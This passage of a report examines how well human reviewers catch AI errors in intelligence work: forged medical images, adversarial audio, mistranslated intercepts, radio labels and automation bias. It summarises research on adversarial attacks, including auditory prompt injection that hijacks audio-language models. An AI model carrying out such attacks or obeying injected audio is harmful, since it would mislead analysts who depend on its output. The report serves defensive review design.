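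Analysts cannot catch even a visible pattern if it hides the object from the model completely, because the picture then never enters the review queue. A program like Van Etten's could help by flagging the patch itself and sending the picture to a person.

### Forged pictures

The most detailed evidence on forged images comes from breast-cancer screening. Zhou and colleagues tested the same kind of forgery on a diagnostic program and, in a separate experiment, on radiologists. They started with 4,346 mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and trained the program to separate cancers from healthy or benign cases. They also trained an image generator to insert cancerous-looking tissue into healthy images and to remove cancerous tissue from images of patients with the disease.

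The diagnostic program correctly classified 363 of the 438 genuine images in its test set. When the researchers ran it on altered versions of those 363, its classification changed for 251, or 69.1 per cent. Removing a tumour changed the result more often than adding one. The program classified 42 of 44 cancer images as healthy after the tumour was removed, and 209 of 319 healthy images as cancerous after the generator added one.

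Many of the altered images did look like cancer, or like its absence, and the program read them accordingly, so it would be slightly misleading to call all of these answers misreadings. The program distinguished cancerous-looking images from healthy-looking ones better when the images were altered than when they were genuine. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.82 on genuine images and 0.94 on altered ones, when the altered appearance counts as the right answer. The generator may have exaggerated the features the program had learned to look for. Making the program more accurate at reading images would not remove this problem, because the fault is in the images.

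The second experiment tested whether five breast-imaging radiologists could see the forgery. Four were senior doctors with 7 to 14 years of experience in the field, and the fifth was a trainee with less than a year. None had a background in machine learning. They marked each image as real, not real or unsure, and could not go back to change an answer.

Each reader first looked at 100 images that she knew were genuine, to get used to their reduced resolution. She then judged another 100, also all genuine, without being told so. In the first mixed session, she judged 436 images, about half of them altered. For training, she then studied 100 sets of three pictures without any explanation, each set showing a genuine image, its altered version and the difference between them. In the second mixed session, she judged 440 new images, again about half altered. The percentages below come from the two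 mixed sessions and count "unsure" answers as wrong.

| Reader and years of experience | Altered images identified, before training | Altered images identified, after training | Genuine images recognised, before training | Genuine images recognised, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13 years) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
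| 4 (7 years) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the readers identified between 29 and 71 per cent of the forgeries. The most experienced of the five did worst, and the one with seven years' experience did best. Five people are too few to prove that experience is useless, but the result gives a service no grounds for assuming that its most senior analyst will be the best at spotting forgeries. Removed tumours were about as hard to notice as added ones. Slower reading did not go with better results. The best reader took 51 minutes over the first mixed session, about seven seconds an image, while the trainee took 136 minutes, about 19 seconds an image, and did little better than guessing.

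Only reader 3 clearly got better at telling forged images from genuine ones after training, although training seems to have helped two readers, hurt one and left two about where they were if one counts only the forgeries they found. To account for false alarms, one can subtract the share of genuine images that a reader rejected from the share of altered ones that she identified. This gap rose from 35 to 48 points for reader 3 and stayed at 65 for reader 4. Reader 2 found 65 per cent of the forgeries after training, up from 51, but she also rejected 51 per cent of the genuine images, up from 35. She had become more suspicious of all the images, and her gap went from 16 points to 14. Reader 5's gap fell from 5 to minus 8, which means that after training she was more likely to reject a genuine image than a forged one.

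Zhou and colleagues read their results more hopefully. They say the training showed promise for the more experienced readers, and they suggest that extra false alarms would be tolerable in a clinic, where a doubtful scan leads to a further examination. An intelligence service has less reason to tolerate them. An analyst who rejects a genuine picture of a launcher may discard the only sighting of it, which would help an opponent who had forged nothing. Half an hour of training with unexplained examples is too weak a test to support training as a remedy.

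The 29-to-71 range doesn't show how badly some readers did at recognising genuine images. In the session made up entirely of genuine images, two of the five readers recognised about 90 per cent as genuine, but the other three recognised only 53 to 60 per cent, even though all five had just studied 100 genuine images. When the next session included forgeries, the readers' accuracy on genuine images mostly rose, in reader 4's case from 60 to 94 per cent, apparently because they could compare the two kinds. A review queue in which forgeries are rare is more like the all-genuine session, so analysts asked to certify each picture as authentic could reject a large part of a clean queue.

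Image resolution also affected the result, although only two readers took part in that comparison. Both were more accurate overall at the lower resolution. Reader 1 identified 61 per cent of the forgeries at that resolution and 29 per cent at the higher one. Reader 2 identified fewer forgeries at the lower resolution but recognised 92 per cent of the genuine images, compared with 65 per cent at the higher one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the sharper forgeries were more plausible. If so, readers in 2021 were partly relying on flaws that better generators would remove. Even the sharper images had only about a sixth of the pixels in an original mammogram, and a reader with the full file might have noticed more.

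The study is limited evidence about intelligence analysts. The readers made no diagnosis, so nobody knows how often a forgery would have led to wrong treatment. They also saw no output from the diagnostic program, so the experiment didn't test whether a reader follows a wrong AI diagnosis, which other radiology studies have examined. They had no patient history or earlier scans, which in a hospital would expose many forgeries immediately. About half the images in the mixed sessions were altered, far more than in any plausible review queue. The missing records and the lack of a diagnosis probably made the readers look worse than they would be in a clinic, while the high share of forgeries and the instruction to look for them probably made them look better.

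In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists in China, with between 4 and 20 years of experience, to judge whether chest X-rays were real or AI-generated. The set held 320 real images of patients with one of four conditions and 1,280 images made by two general-purpose models that anyone can buy access to. The radiologists did not know that four in five images were fake. They identified 45.0 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6 per cent of the real images as fake.

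Readers caught 56.1 per cent of the fakes when the model worked only from a written description of the patient and the disease, but 34.0 per cent when it also had a real X-ray of a healthy person of similar age and the same sex to start from. A forger of satellite pictures would likewise start from a real image, since it is easier to add damage to a real picture of a base than to invent a base. The forger in the Iranian newspaper case worked this way.

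The four readers also disagreed about which images were fake. Their agreement on the fakes made from real X-rays was only slightly better than chance, at 0.13 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This makes it less likely that analysts can learn a reliable list of giveaways, because experts using the same list would have picked the same images.

Wang and colleagues then showed readers the fakes they had missed, each beside a corresponding real image, and asked which of the two was fake. Readers did better when they could compare. An imagery analyst could similarly compare an image with an earlier picture of the same place from a source the service trusts. The experiment somewhat overstates how well this method works, because readers knew that exactly one picture in each pair was fake, and an analyst comparing two pictures of a harbour does not know that.

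The two studies suggest that a specialist judging by eye alone will miss roughly half of well-made forgeries, and sometimes two-thirds. Neither study tested overhead images. Mammograms and chest X-rays come in a few standard views, so a specialist knows what a normal one looks like, while the ground seen from above varies far more. But an outdoor scene has to obey more rules. Shadows must fall in one direction and match the time of day, a lorry that has moved over wet ground must leave tracks, and the tide in a port must be at the right height. Analysts who know these rules may do better than the radiologists, but it would be unwise to rely on that without a test.

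*With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, a February 2026 trade press article in Biometric Update, describes a NATO experiment that placed controlled deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images made with AI, in a realistic war scenario to see how they affected experienced operational planners. This setting is much closer to that of an intelligence service than a radiology reading room is, because the participants had to plan a war as well as notice fakes. The article gives the account of Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection and took part in the experiment, so the headline's claim deserves some caution.

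An analyst may learn more from an image's origin than from the image itself. Pierson notes that imagery for analytic production in American agencies must meet provenance standards, meaning that its origin is known and documented. An opponent would struggle to replace an image that comes directly from an agency's own satellite. Pierson also wants agencies to use commercial and publicly available imagery as their first layer of information, then verify it with classified sources. This would give analysts far more material but also expose them to sources in which forgeries circulate. Her plan depends on agencies verifying the imagery every time, even when it looks convincing and the classified satellite is elsewhere.

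### Decoys

Unlike a forged picture, a photograph of a plywood launcher is genuine, and only the launcher is fake. The file is unaltered and its provenance is sound, so software that looks for traces of editing will correctly find none. The radiologists' catch rates are also weak evidence of how well analysts would spot decoys, because the radiologists were looking for signs of digital manipulation.

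An analyst can still judge the scene around the object. A real launcher usually has a crew, support vehicles and tracks, and is likely to move over several days. A decoy that sits alone in a field for a week with no footprints around it may be recognisable as a fake. A determined opponent can remove these clues by driving a lorry around the decoy, parking a fuel truck beside it and moving it at night. This takes more work, so skilled analysts are still useful, because an opponent who has to stage the whole scene can field fewer decoys.

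### Radar and infrared pictures

Specialists disagree about how well people can interpret pictures that don't resemble ordinary sight. Garza, Hellstern and colleagues, of the defence company Lockheed Martin and the AI firm Bedrock Research, say that a person can switch from ordinary pictures to radar pictures and make sense of them without preparation, whereas AI models typically need further training for each new kind of sensor. Zhang and colleagues, as described earlier, think a layperson probably could not tell one military vehicle from another in a radar picture. Other radar researchers estimate that learning to do so may take months of training and years of practice.

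The two views are compatible if they concern different tasks. Almost anyone can find the coastline, the runway and the bright shapes of ships in a radar picture, but naming the type of a vehicle is much harder. A radar satellite looks at the ground from the side, so tall objects appear to lean towards it, and the same vehicle can look different when it turns a few degrees. Metal corners appear bright and smooth surfaces appear dark. A person interpreting such a picture in Garza and colleagues' way could confirm that the detector has found a large metal object on a road but be unable to tell whether it is a launcher or a cement mixer, which is what reviewers of a targeting queue have to decide.

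An analyst who cannot identify the vehicle in a radar image has no independent opinion to compare with the software's. Once the software labels a bright blob "launcher," it looks like a launcher to that analyst. The analyst can neither see the true content nor judge whether the image is unusual, because both require knowing what an unaltered radar image of that vehicle looks like. A specialist would notice the bright reflections that Zhang and colleagues added to their radar images, but anyone else would see them as more ordinary reflections.

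Infrared pictures are easier to interpret. They record heat, and a vehicle or a person often keeps a recognisable outline, so an untrained viewer can usually tell a lorry from a cow. Telling one type of vehicle from another is harder. An engine that has been running shows as a hot spot, so the lack of one can expose a decoy, unless the opponent has put a heater inside. Around dawn and dusk, an object and the ground behind it can reach the same temperature, and the object may fade from the picture even if no opponent has tried to hide it.

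This gives a service with few specialists a sensible order for assigning them. Ordinary pictures need the least special training, infrared pictures need some, radar pictures need a great deal, and some signals are unreadable to people until software has processed them. Software is spreading fastest where people are scarce. Developers of one radar-reading model report that it identified fine details of vehicles with 98 per cent accuracy on a test collection, but they also warn of pitfalls in their experimental setup that could make such results misleading. If a service stops training radar specialists because of a score like that, it will lose the only people who could tell when the model is no longer that accurate.

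RAND's 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues recalls the Second World War contest between Allied and Axis radar and the devices each side built to defeat it. Each side could expect its equipment to stop working at some point, and the study stresses how quickly they recognised this, withdrew the equipment and replaced it. Radar operators learned of some countermeasures when their screens filled with echoes that could not all be aircraft. An image altered to mislead an AI model may give no such visible sign. The analyst sees a box around a vehicle with a plausible label and a high score, and only someone who can identify the vehicle from the image itself could tell that the label is wrong.

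## Checking intercepted speech, translations and radio signals

An imagery analyst can check a doubtful label by looking at the picture, but a signals analyst who doubts a transcript has to find the recording, play it and understand it, and it may be a ten-minute call in a dialect the analyst doesn't speak. Some signals, such as radar pulses and encrypted data, have no words to listen to. Reviewers of intercepts therefore usually read a transcript, a translation or a transmitter label that software has produced. Errors are rarely obvious from the text alone. The false transcript "continue forward", described earlier, reads as naturally as what the speaker said.

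Mistakes also become harder to see as software passes them along. If a speech recogniser gets a word wrong, a translation program may build a sensible sentence around it, and a language model may put that sentence into a summary. Someone who reads only the finished report has little reason to ask whether anyone checked the intercept. The false report about a Chinese ship, mentioned earlier, began when a US military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship, according to the Times of Israel's *Faulty US intel report produced with AI almost started war with China*, which relays a CNN report. Military planes were in the air before officials investigated further and realised that a chatbot had helped to write the report.

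### What listeners hear in altered recordings

Most listening tests on altered audio date from 2018 to 2024. The speech recognisers they used are now outdated, but human hearing hasn't changed, so the findings about listeners remain more relevant than those about software. The listeners were volunteers, not linguists or signals analysts.

The most useful finding for a reviewer is that people still hear the true words in audio altered to fool a machine. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners, nearly all with good English and most in quiet surroundings, wrote down what they heard in several altered versions of a recording. None of the alterations stopped them from transcribing the speech correctly, and only three people heard any other words in the background. *SirenAttack* (2019) tested single spoken commands online and gave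 listeners ten words to choose from, including "stop", "go" and "left". Listeners identified none of the altered clips as the wrong word that the machine had reported.

Listeners almost never hear the hidden words that a speech recognition system transcribes. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), 22 non-native speakers each transcribed 21 clips, replaying them as often as they liked, and did not recover the hidden text. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people heard each clip three times. The experimenters first asked whether anything sounded abnormal, then said that the clip contained a voice and asked for its words, and finally offered a list of possible phrases. Some people noticed something odd, but nobody could write down the hidden phrase. On five of the six clips, only one or two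 people picked the right phrase even with the list. An analyst who listens for a hidden message will therefore probably find nothing, but can still catch the error by comparing the words they hear with the transcript.

Whether listeners notice the alteration itself depends on the question they are asked. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested listeners on clips altered to work when played aloud in a room. When asked whether a single clip contained noise, listeners said yes for 6 per cent of clean clips and 83 per cent of the best-hidden altered ones. They correctly chose the original from a pair of clips 89 per cent of the time, and when asked whether two clips were identical, they noticed a difference 71 per cent of the time. The first question is the closest to a signals analyst's real work, because the analyst has no clean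 copy of an intercept to compare.

The 83 per cent figure is less encouraging for intercepts, which are not normally clean. In the 2023 test, listeners rated 82 per cent of the untouched recordings as clean but only 36 per cent of the best-hidden alterations, so they clearly noticed something, but it was mostly noise. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), people heard altered clips through a loudspeaker and called them noisy 72 per cent of the time, normal 13 per cent and speech in the background 15 per cent. They recognised fewer than 4 per cent of the hidden commands, even after a second listen. An analyst expects noise on a crackling field radio, so hearing it may not raise suspicion.

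Machines recognise words in some recordings that sound like pure noise to people. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) re-examined such recordings that earlier volunteers had failed to transcribe, because people may partly understand a message they can't write down. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018), 17 people listened to nonsense syllables that the assistant had accepted as commands. Three recognised one command, "turn on light", and eight found no meaning in any of the clips. Some of the others wrote down words that were not there, such as "hands off the yacht". A reviewer who hears only gibberish has good grounds for rejecting a clear sentence in the transcript, but should be wary of replacing it with one of their own.

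*Dompteur* (2021) describes a speech recogniser that forces an attacker's alterations into the range that people can hear. Its developers confirmed this by asking listeners to rank the sound quality of altered speech, music and birdsong. This kind of defence suits human review because an attack that still succeeds is more likely to leave something a person could notice, but it helps only reviewers who listen to the audio, not those who read only the transcript.

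The newest experiments concern audio-language models, which answer questions about a recording as well as transcribing it. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) covers 13 of them. The altered recordings would sound like speech in a slightly echoing room. The experimenters judged how well they had hidden the change by measuring the difference between the original and altered signals. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) uses a loudness limit as evidence that people would not notice. Neither measure is as good as asking people, since the 2019 listeners heard noise in 83 per cent of clips designed to conceal it. In one of the 2025 tests, a model asked to translate speech into French transcribed it in English instead. Without hearing the audio, a reviewer would notice that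 at once but would miss a fluent French sentence with the wrong meaning.

A recording can also mislead a model even if no one has tampered with it. In one example from *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a woman asks whether she just heard a car horn. There was no horn, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro described one and, when asked, placed it between the eighth and twelfth seconds. Another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, accepted false premises of this sort 28 per cent of the time when they came as text and 95 per cent when they were in the audio. If a caller asks whether that was a helicopter, a summary may therefore report one when there was none. Someone who plays the call will hear the mistake.

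The listening tests probably overstate how well a checker would do at work. The clips were short, and the volunteers had nothing to do but listen. Those who transcribed the clips worked from scratch, whereas a checker normally has the machine's version on the screen and may hear what it has led them to expect. Careful listening also would not catch two callers who know they are being overheard and stage a false conversation, because the call itself would be real.

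### Translation errors in Israeli intelligence work

The best-documented cases of reviewers failing to check the original recording or document come from Israel. In the reported cases, software made mistakes with ordinary speech and documents, and the people checking it missed some of them or caught them by luck. None of these cases involved an attack on the software.

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) describes the Israeli military using Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages. An intelligence officer told the reporters he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In his example, given in the longer Associated Press version of the February 2025 investigation, the Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade's launch tube also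 means "payment". The software's translation used the wrong meaning, and the person verifying it at first missed the error, which could have put people talking about payments on target lists. The officer said he happened to be there and caught it.

The word sounds the same in both meanings, so replaying the recording would not have been enough. The checker had to work out from the conversation whether the speakers were discussing weapons or money. A listener can correct a misheard word from the sound alone, but correcting a misunderstood word takes knowledge of the language and enough of the call to understand the context.

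A person's profile showed when an intercepted call took place and who was on it, but checkers had to take an extra step to hear the audio or see a translated transcript. The same officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic that was the only incriminating evidence attached to several people's profiles. Any Arabic reader who opened it could have seen that it was a list of at least 1,000 students taking exams.

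The military said that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any phone conversation translated from Arabic and any intelligence used to identify a target. It also said that its analysts examine targets independently, together with high-ranking officers, and that AI tools produce more targets "but not at the expense of accuracy". The review rule is a good one, and the "payment" error was eventually caught. But a qualified person had already reviewed that translation, so a reviewer who knows Arabic can still miss errors. The accounts of error come from unnamed officers, and outsiders cannot tell how common such mistakes were.

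+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that such a review did not cover everyone who acted on translations. Its sources said commanders in the West Bank could read intercepts in Hebrew and select people for arrest without knowing Arabic or going through the language centres of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the military's rule concerned targets and the sources were describing arrests. The military told the magazine that professionals lead a "rigorous process" whenever it uses technological tools.

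An internal audit found that some Arabic-language AI systems failed to understand important slang, according to two former senior military leaders cited in the NZ Herald. One former senior official also said that reports to leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI. Without that information, a general cannot tell whether to ask for a linguist. Some of the arrangements have probably changed since, because Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to some of its technology in September 2025 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

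These ordinary errors are relevant to deliberate ones because the same people would have to catch both, using the same screens and recordings. An opponent who learns which slang the software misunderstands can also use it on purpose, without altering any audio. Altered audio, however, can be easier for a person to catch. The "payment" error came from an ambiguous word, which can mislead a person too, while an alteration aimed at a speech recogniser usually leaves the true words clear to anyone who plays the clip and knows the language.

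One reason readers of translations don't go back and listen to the original is that good prose inspires confidence. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study with 89 people, found that clumsy wording reduced readers' trust much more than wrong meaning did. It also notes that Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 because of a wrong Facebook translation. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites later evidence that readers use fluency as a shortcut for judging a whole translation. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) points out that users usually know little or nothing of one of the two languages, so many have nothing else to judge by. Current language models write smoothly, so clumsy wording is disappearing as a warning sign while the errors remain.

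The only measurement of how much accuracy analysts lose by working from machine translations comes from commercial call handling. In *Bootstrapping Multilingual Intent Models via Machine Translation for Dialog Automation* (2018), analysts labelled what callers wanted. Spanish speakers working from Spanish transcripts made errors 24.4 per cent of the time, while English speakers working from machine translations of those transcripts made errors 33.9 per cent of the time. Software labelling the same translations had an error rate of 31.8 per cent. When people corrected the translations first, the English speakers' error rate fell to 25.9 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from translation errors that the analysts could not make up for. The software is old, and labelling a customer's request is much easier than judging a threat.

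### What a radio operator can check on a screen

A radio classifier identifies the type of a transmission, a task that Scholl (2019), in *Classification of Radio Signals and HF Transmission Modes with Deep Learning*, calls essential in signals intelligence. The operator checks the classifier's label against a spectrogram, which plots frequency against time and shows signal strength as brightness. *Classification of simulated radio signals using Wide Residual Networks* (2018), a study of signals for the search for extraterrestrial life, notes that people regularly classify signals by inspecting spectrograms.

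A person can see how wide a signal is, how long it lasts, whether it repeats and how many tones it uses. If the classifier reports a voice radio but the screen shows short identical pulses at regular intervals, the label is wrong and the transmitter may well be a radar. The amateur radio mode Olivia 4/250 uses four tones in a band 250 hertz wide, so an operator who measures 500 hertz can reject that label. A better test for an unencrypted signal is to decode it as the type the classifier named. If readable text comes out, the label is almost certainly right.

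Operators cannot detect some other errors by looking at the signal. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (2016) reports that two kinds of analogue voice transmission become indistinguishable when the speaker falls silent, because only a steady tone remains. An operator can wait for someone to speak, but a short recording may contain no speech. The display can also hide detail. To separate two tones 10 hertz apart, it has to analyse about a tenth of a second of signal at once, which blurs together any pulses shorter than that. The operator should therefore look at a doubtful signal at more than one setting. Even a signal that looks right at every setting may come from a transmitter imitating another type.

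No published experiment appears to have measured how often radio operators catch a classifier's wrong label, whether or not an opponent caused the error, so an intelligence service should not assume a catch rate for them. The studies above tested software. *Digital Operating Mode Classification of Real-World Amateur Radio Transmissions* (2025), which trained computer vision models on spectrograms of 98 signal variants, calls manual classification uneconomical because there are so many signal types. If so, checking every label by hand would be uneconomical too, and a service will have to choose which labels an operator examines.

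### Three rules for going back to the recording

An intelligence service can let reviewers read only the translation, have linguists spot-check the audio, or have a linguist listen to every passage that the report's conclusion depends on. Linguists are scarce. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) notes that in 2016 fewer than 500 people in all three British armed services had professional working proficiency in a foreign language, and that in 2023 only three of eight active-duty US Army special operations formations met their language target.

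The following figures are invented to compare the rules. Suppose a service intercepts 1,000 five-minute calls a day and software mistranslates something important in 20 of them. Ten of the errors make a harmless call look incriminating and end up in reports. The other ten make an important call look harmless, so nobody reports those calls. The day's reports rest on 60 decisive passages, each two minutes long with its context. Linguists need three minutes to check each minute of audio and, optimistically, catch every error they hear.

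| Rule | Linguist hours a day | False alarms in reports corrected | Hidden calls recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the translation only | 0 | Only those that make no sense | Almost none |
| Spot-check 50 random calls | 12.5 | About 1 in every 2 days | About 1 in every 2 days |
| Hear all 60 decisive passages | 6 | All 10 | 0 |
| Hear every call | 250 | All 10 | All 10 |

Having linguists listen to every decisive passage takes half as much of their time as the spot check and corrects far more of the errors that could get someone killed. But they would never hear the calls that software made look dull, which is how an opponent with something to hide would want its calls to look. Of the three rules that linguists have time for, only a random sample reaches those calls. Listening to the decisive passages and 20 random calls would take 11 hours a day, less than the larger spot check alone.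 Over a week, the sample should turn up one or two hidden calls, and like the random checks of unflagged imagery, it would serve mainly as a warning that calls are being hidden.

Software could select some of the calls for review, instead of choosing them all at random. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) proposes using language models to flag translations likely to contain a critical error, but acknowledges that false positives and automation bias remain risks. A program that compares a translation with the transcript will also find nothing wrong if the recogniser transcribed the speech incorrectly, because the translation repeats the mistake. The flags could direct linguists to more of the ordinary translation errors, but they should not replace the random sample.

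Whichever rule a service adopts, each passage in a report should include a note on whether a linguist has heard the recording, read only the transcript, or done neither. The note takes almost no time to write, and it lets the next reader see whether the words are a person's account of the call or a machine's.

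## Overruling the machine when it is wrong

An analyst who has the right picture open and the skill to recognize a cement mixer in it can still confirm the software's label of "launcher". Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake for more than 30 years, first with pilots, then with doctors, and recently with officer cadets. None of the experiments described below tested intelligence analysts or used inputs that an opponent had altered. But in most of them, the experimenters deliberately made the software fail at times they chose, which is roughly what an opponent tries to do.

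### Why people accept a wrong answer

In a 1992 flight simulator experiment, pilots had to deal with an engine fire. Some used an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

Across many experiments the average effect is milder. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies with a focus on healthcare and judged the effect to be fairly robust across fields. Wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, so doctors who would have made 20 wrong decisions unaided would make about 25. In 6 per cent of cases, clinicians dropped their own correct decision for the program's incorrect one. They also note that most research finds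 better overall performance with a decision aid than without one, so removing the software would probably cause more errors than it prevented.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the American patient safety magazine PSQH, gives several reasons why people defer to machines. They prefer the option that takes the least thought, they believe the machine is better at the task, and they try less hard when they feel that it shares the work. An analyst with 300 detections to review could easily do all of this without noticing.

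Much of the harm happens while the person is checking the evidence, before they decide anything. In an experiment on software that helps doctors prescribe, participants could open drug references that would have exposed a wrong recommendation. Fewer opened the relevant references when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no software, and participants who spent less of their time on the references made more errors. An imagery analyst who sees the label "launcher" might likewise look for a long vehicle with a tube on top, find something close enough, and not count the axles.

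In their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) concluded that the errors are associated with the mental load of the task and don't occur only when people are multitasking. They also found that few studies had compared people using a decision aid with a control group and reported whether the difference was statistically significant. Automation bias is therefore easier to demonstrate than to measure, and a percentage from one setting needs testing before anyone applies it to another.

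In the research that Lyell and Coiera reviewed, people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which discusses medical software, adds that users are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift. Checking feels like wasted effort after a thousand good answers, whereas people who have just seen the software fail have a reason to check its next answer.

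Some of this deference is reasonable, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that each vehicle either is a launcher or is not, that the software is right 98 per cent of the time, and that a reviewer working alone is right 84 per cent of the time, the figure that Manson reported for soldiers identifying tanks. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, one of them must be wrong:

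software right and reviewer wrong: 0.98 × 0.16 ≈ 0.157

software wrong and reviewer right: 0.02 × 0.84 ≈ 0.017

The software is therefore right in about 90 per cent of disagreements (0.157 out of 0.174). A reviewer who always deferred to the software would be right more often than one who always kept to their own judgement, but would have a catch rate of zero.

The reviewer can do better than either by considering how clear each picture is. If the drum of the cement mixer is plainly visible, the reviewer may be right 99.5 per cent of the time on such pictures, and by the same calculation the software would then be right in only about 20 per cent of disagreements. To overrule the software well, reviewers must look closely enough to form a view and know when that view is good enough to outweigh the software's record.

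### Friend or enemy: the aircraft experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, four of its allies in Asia and Europe, Russia, and China. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented adults in cities.

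Participants judged from the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, part of the aeroplane was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The experimenters described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

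Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know a little about AI trust it more than those who know nothing or a lot.

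Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, though, because half of the recommendations were right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how a reviewer who can see the right answer would behave. Participants who did well in practice are a better guide. Even those with a perfect score changed their answer after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent among those who got every practice picture wrong.

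When the recommendation came from a human analyst with extensive training, participants switched about 24 per cent of the time, regardless of how well they had done during practice. With AI advice, the skilled participants switched less often. If the same is true in a targeting cell, a wrong label becomes harder to challenge once an analyst has confirmed it, because the next reviewer sees a trained colleague's judgement instead of a program's.

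Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed how often people followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check all the identifying features against a guide.

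| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Model's estimate for following wrong advice, from rounds with wrong advice only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it was right in about half the rounds. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it in 143 of 796 rounds, or 18 per cent, and the cadets in 20 of 258, or 8 per cent. The statistical model, which used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and background in and attitudes to AI, produced nearly the same percentages. Someone judging a review should use the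 higher pair, because it shows what people do when the machine is wrong.

Even the higher pair of rates probably understates how often reviewers who start with the right answer give it up. Some participants had already answered wrongly, so the wrong advice matched their answer and they had no reason to change it. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (52 per cent of the time for the public and 77 per cent for the cadets), participants who started with the right answer gave it up about 35 per cent of the time in the public sample and 10 per cent among the cadets. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

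The figures for right advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion every round in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch, and they conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But a participant whose first answer was right had no reason to switch. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 199 of their 229 supposed rejections would be agreement and only about 30 would be refusals. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than civilians do, but it is weak evidence on whether they refuse right advice as often.

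It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, being a cadet predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, but background in AI and practice score did not. The samples also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public leaned clearly the other way. This doubt alone might explain why the cadets did better.

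In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from earlier experiments that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The West Point result weakens that conclusion but does not refute it, because the cadets still followed some of the wrong advice.

Both aircraft experiments lack features of real review that could make people more deferential. The advice was no better than chance, so participants never saw a long run of correct answers that might have built their trust. They made each decision in seconds, in a survey that took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on it. Neither experiment could test omission errors, which an opponent tries to cause by hiding a launcher from the software, because participants had no chance to change their answer in the rounds without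 a recommendation.

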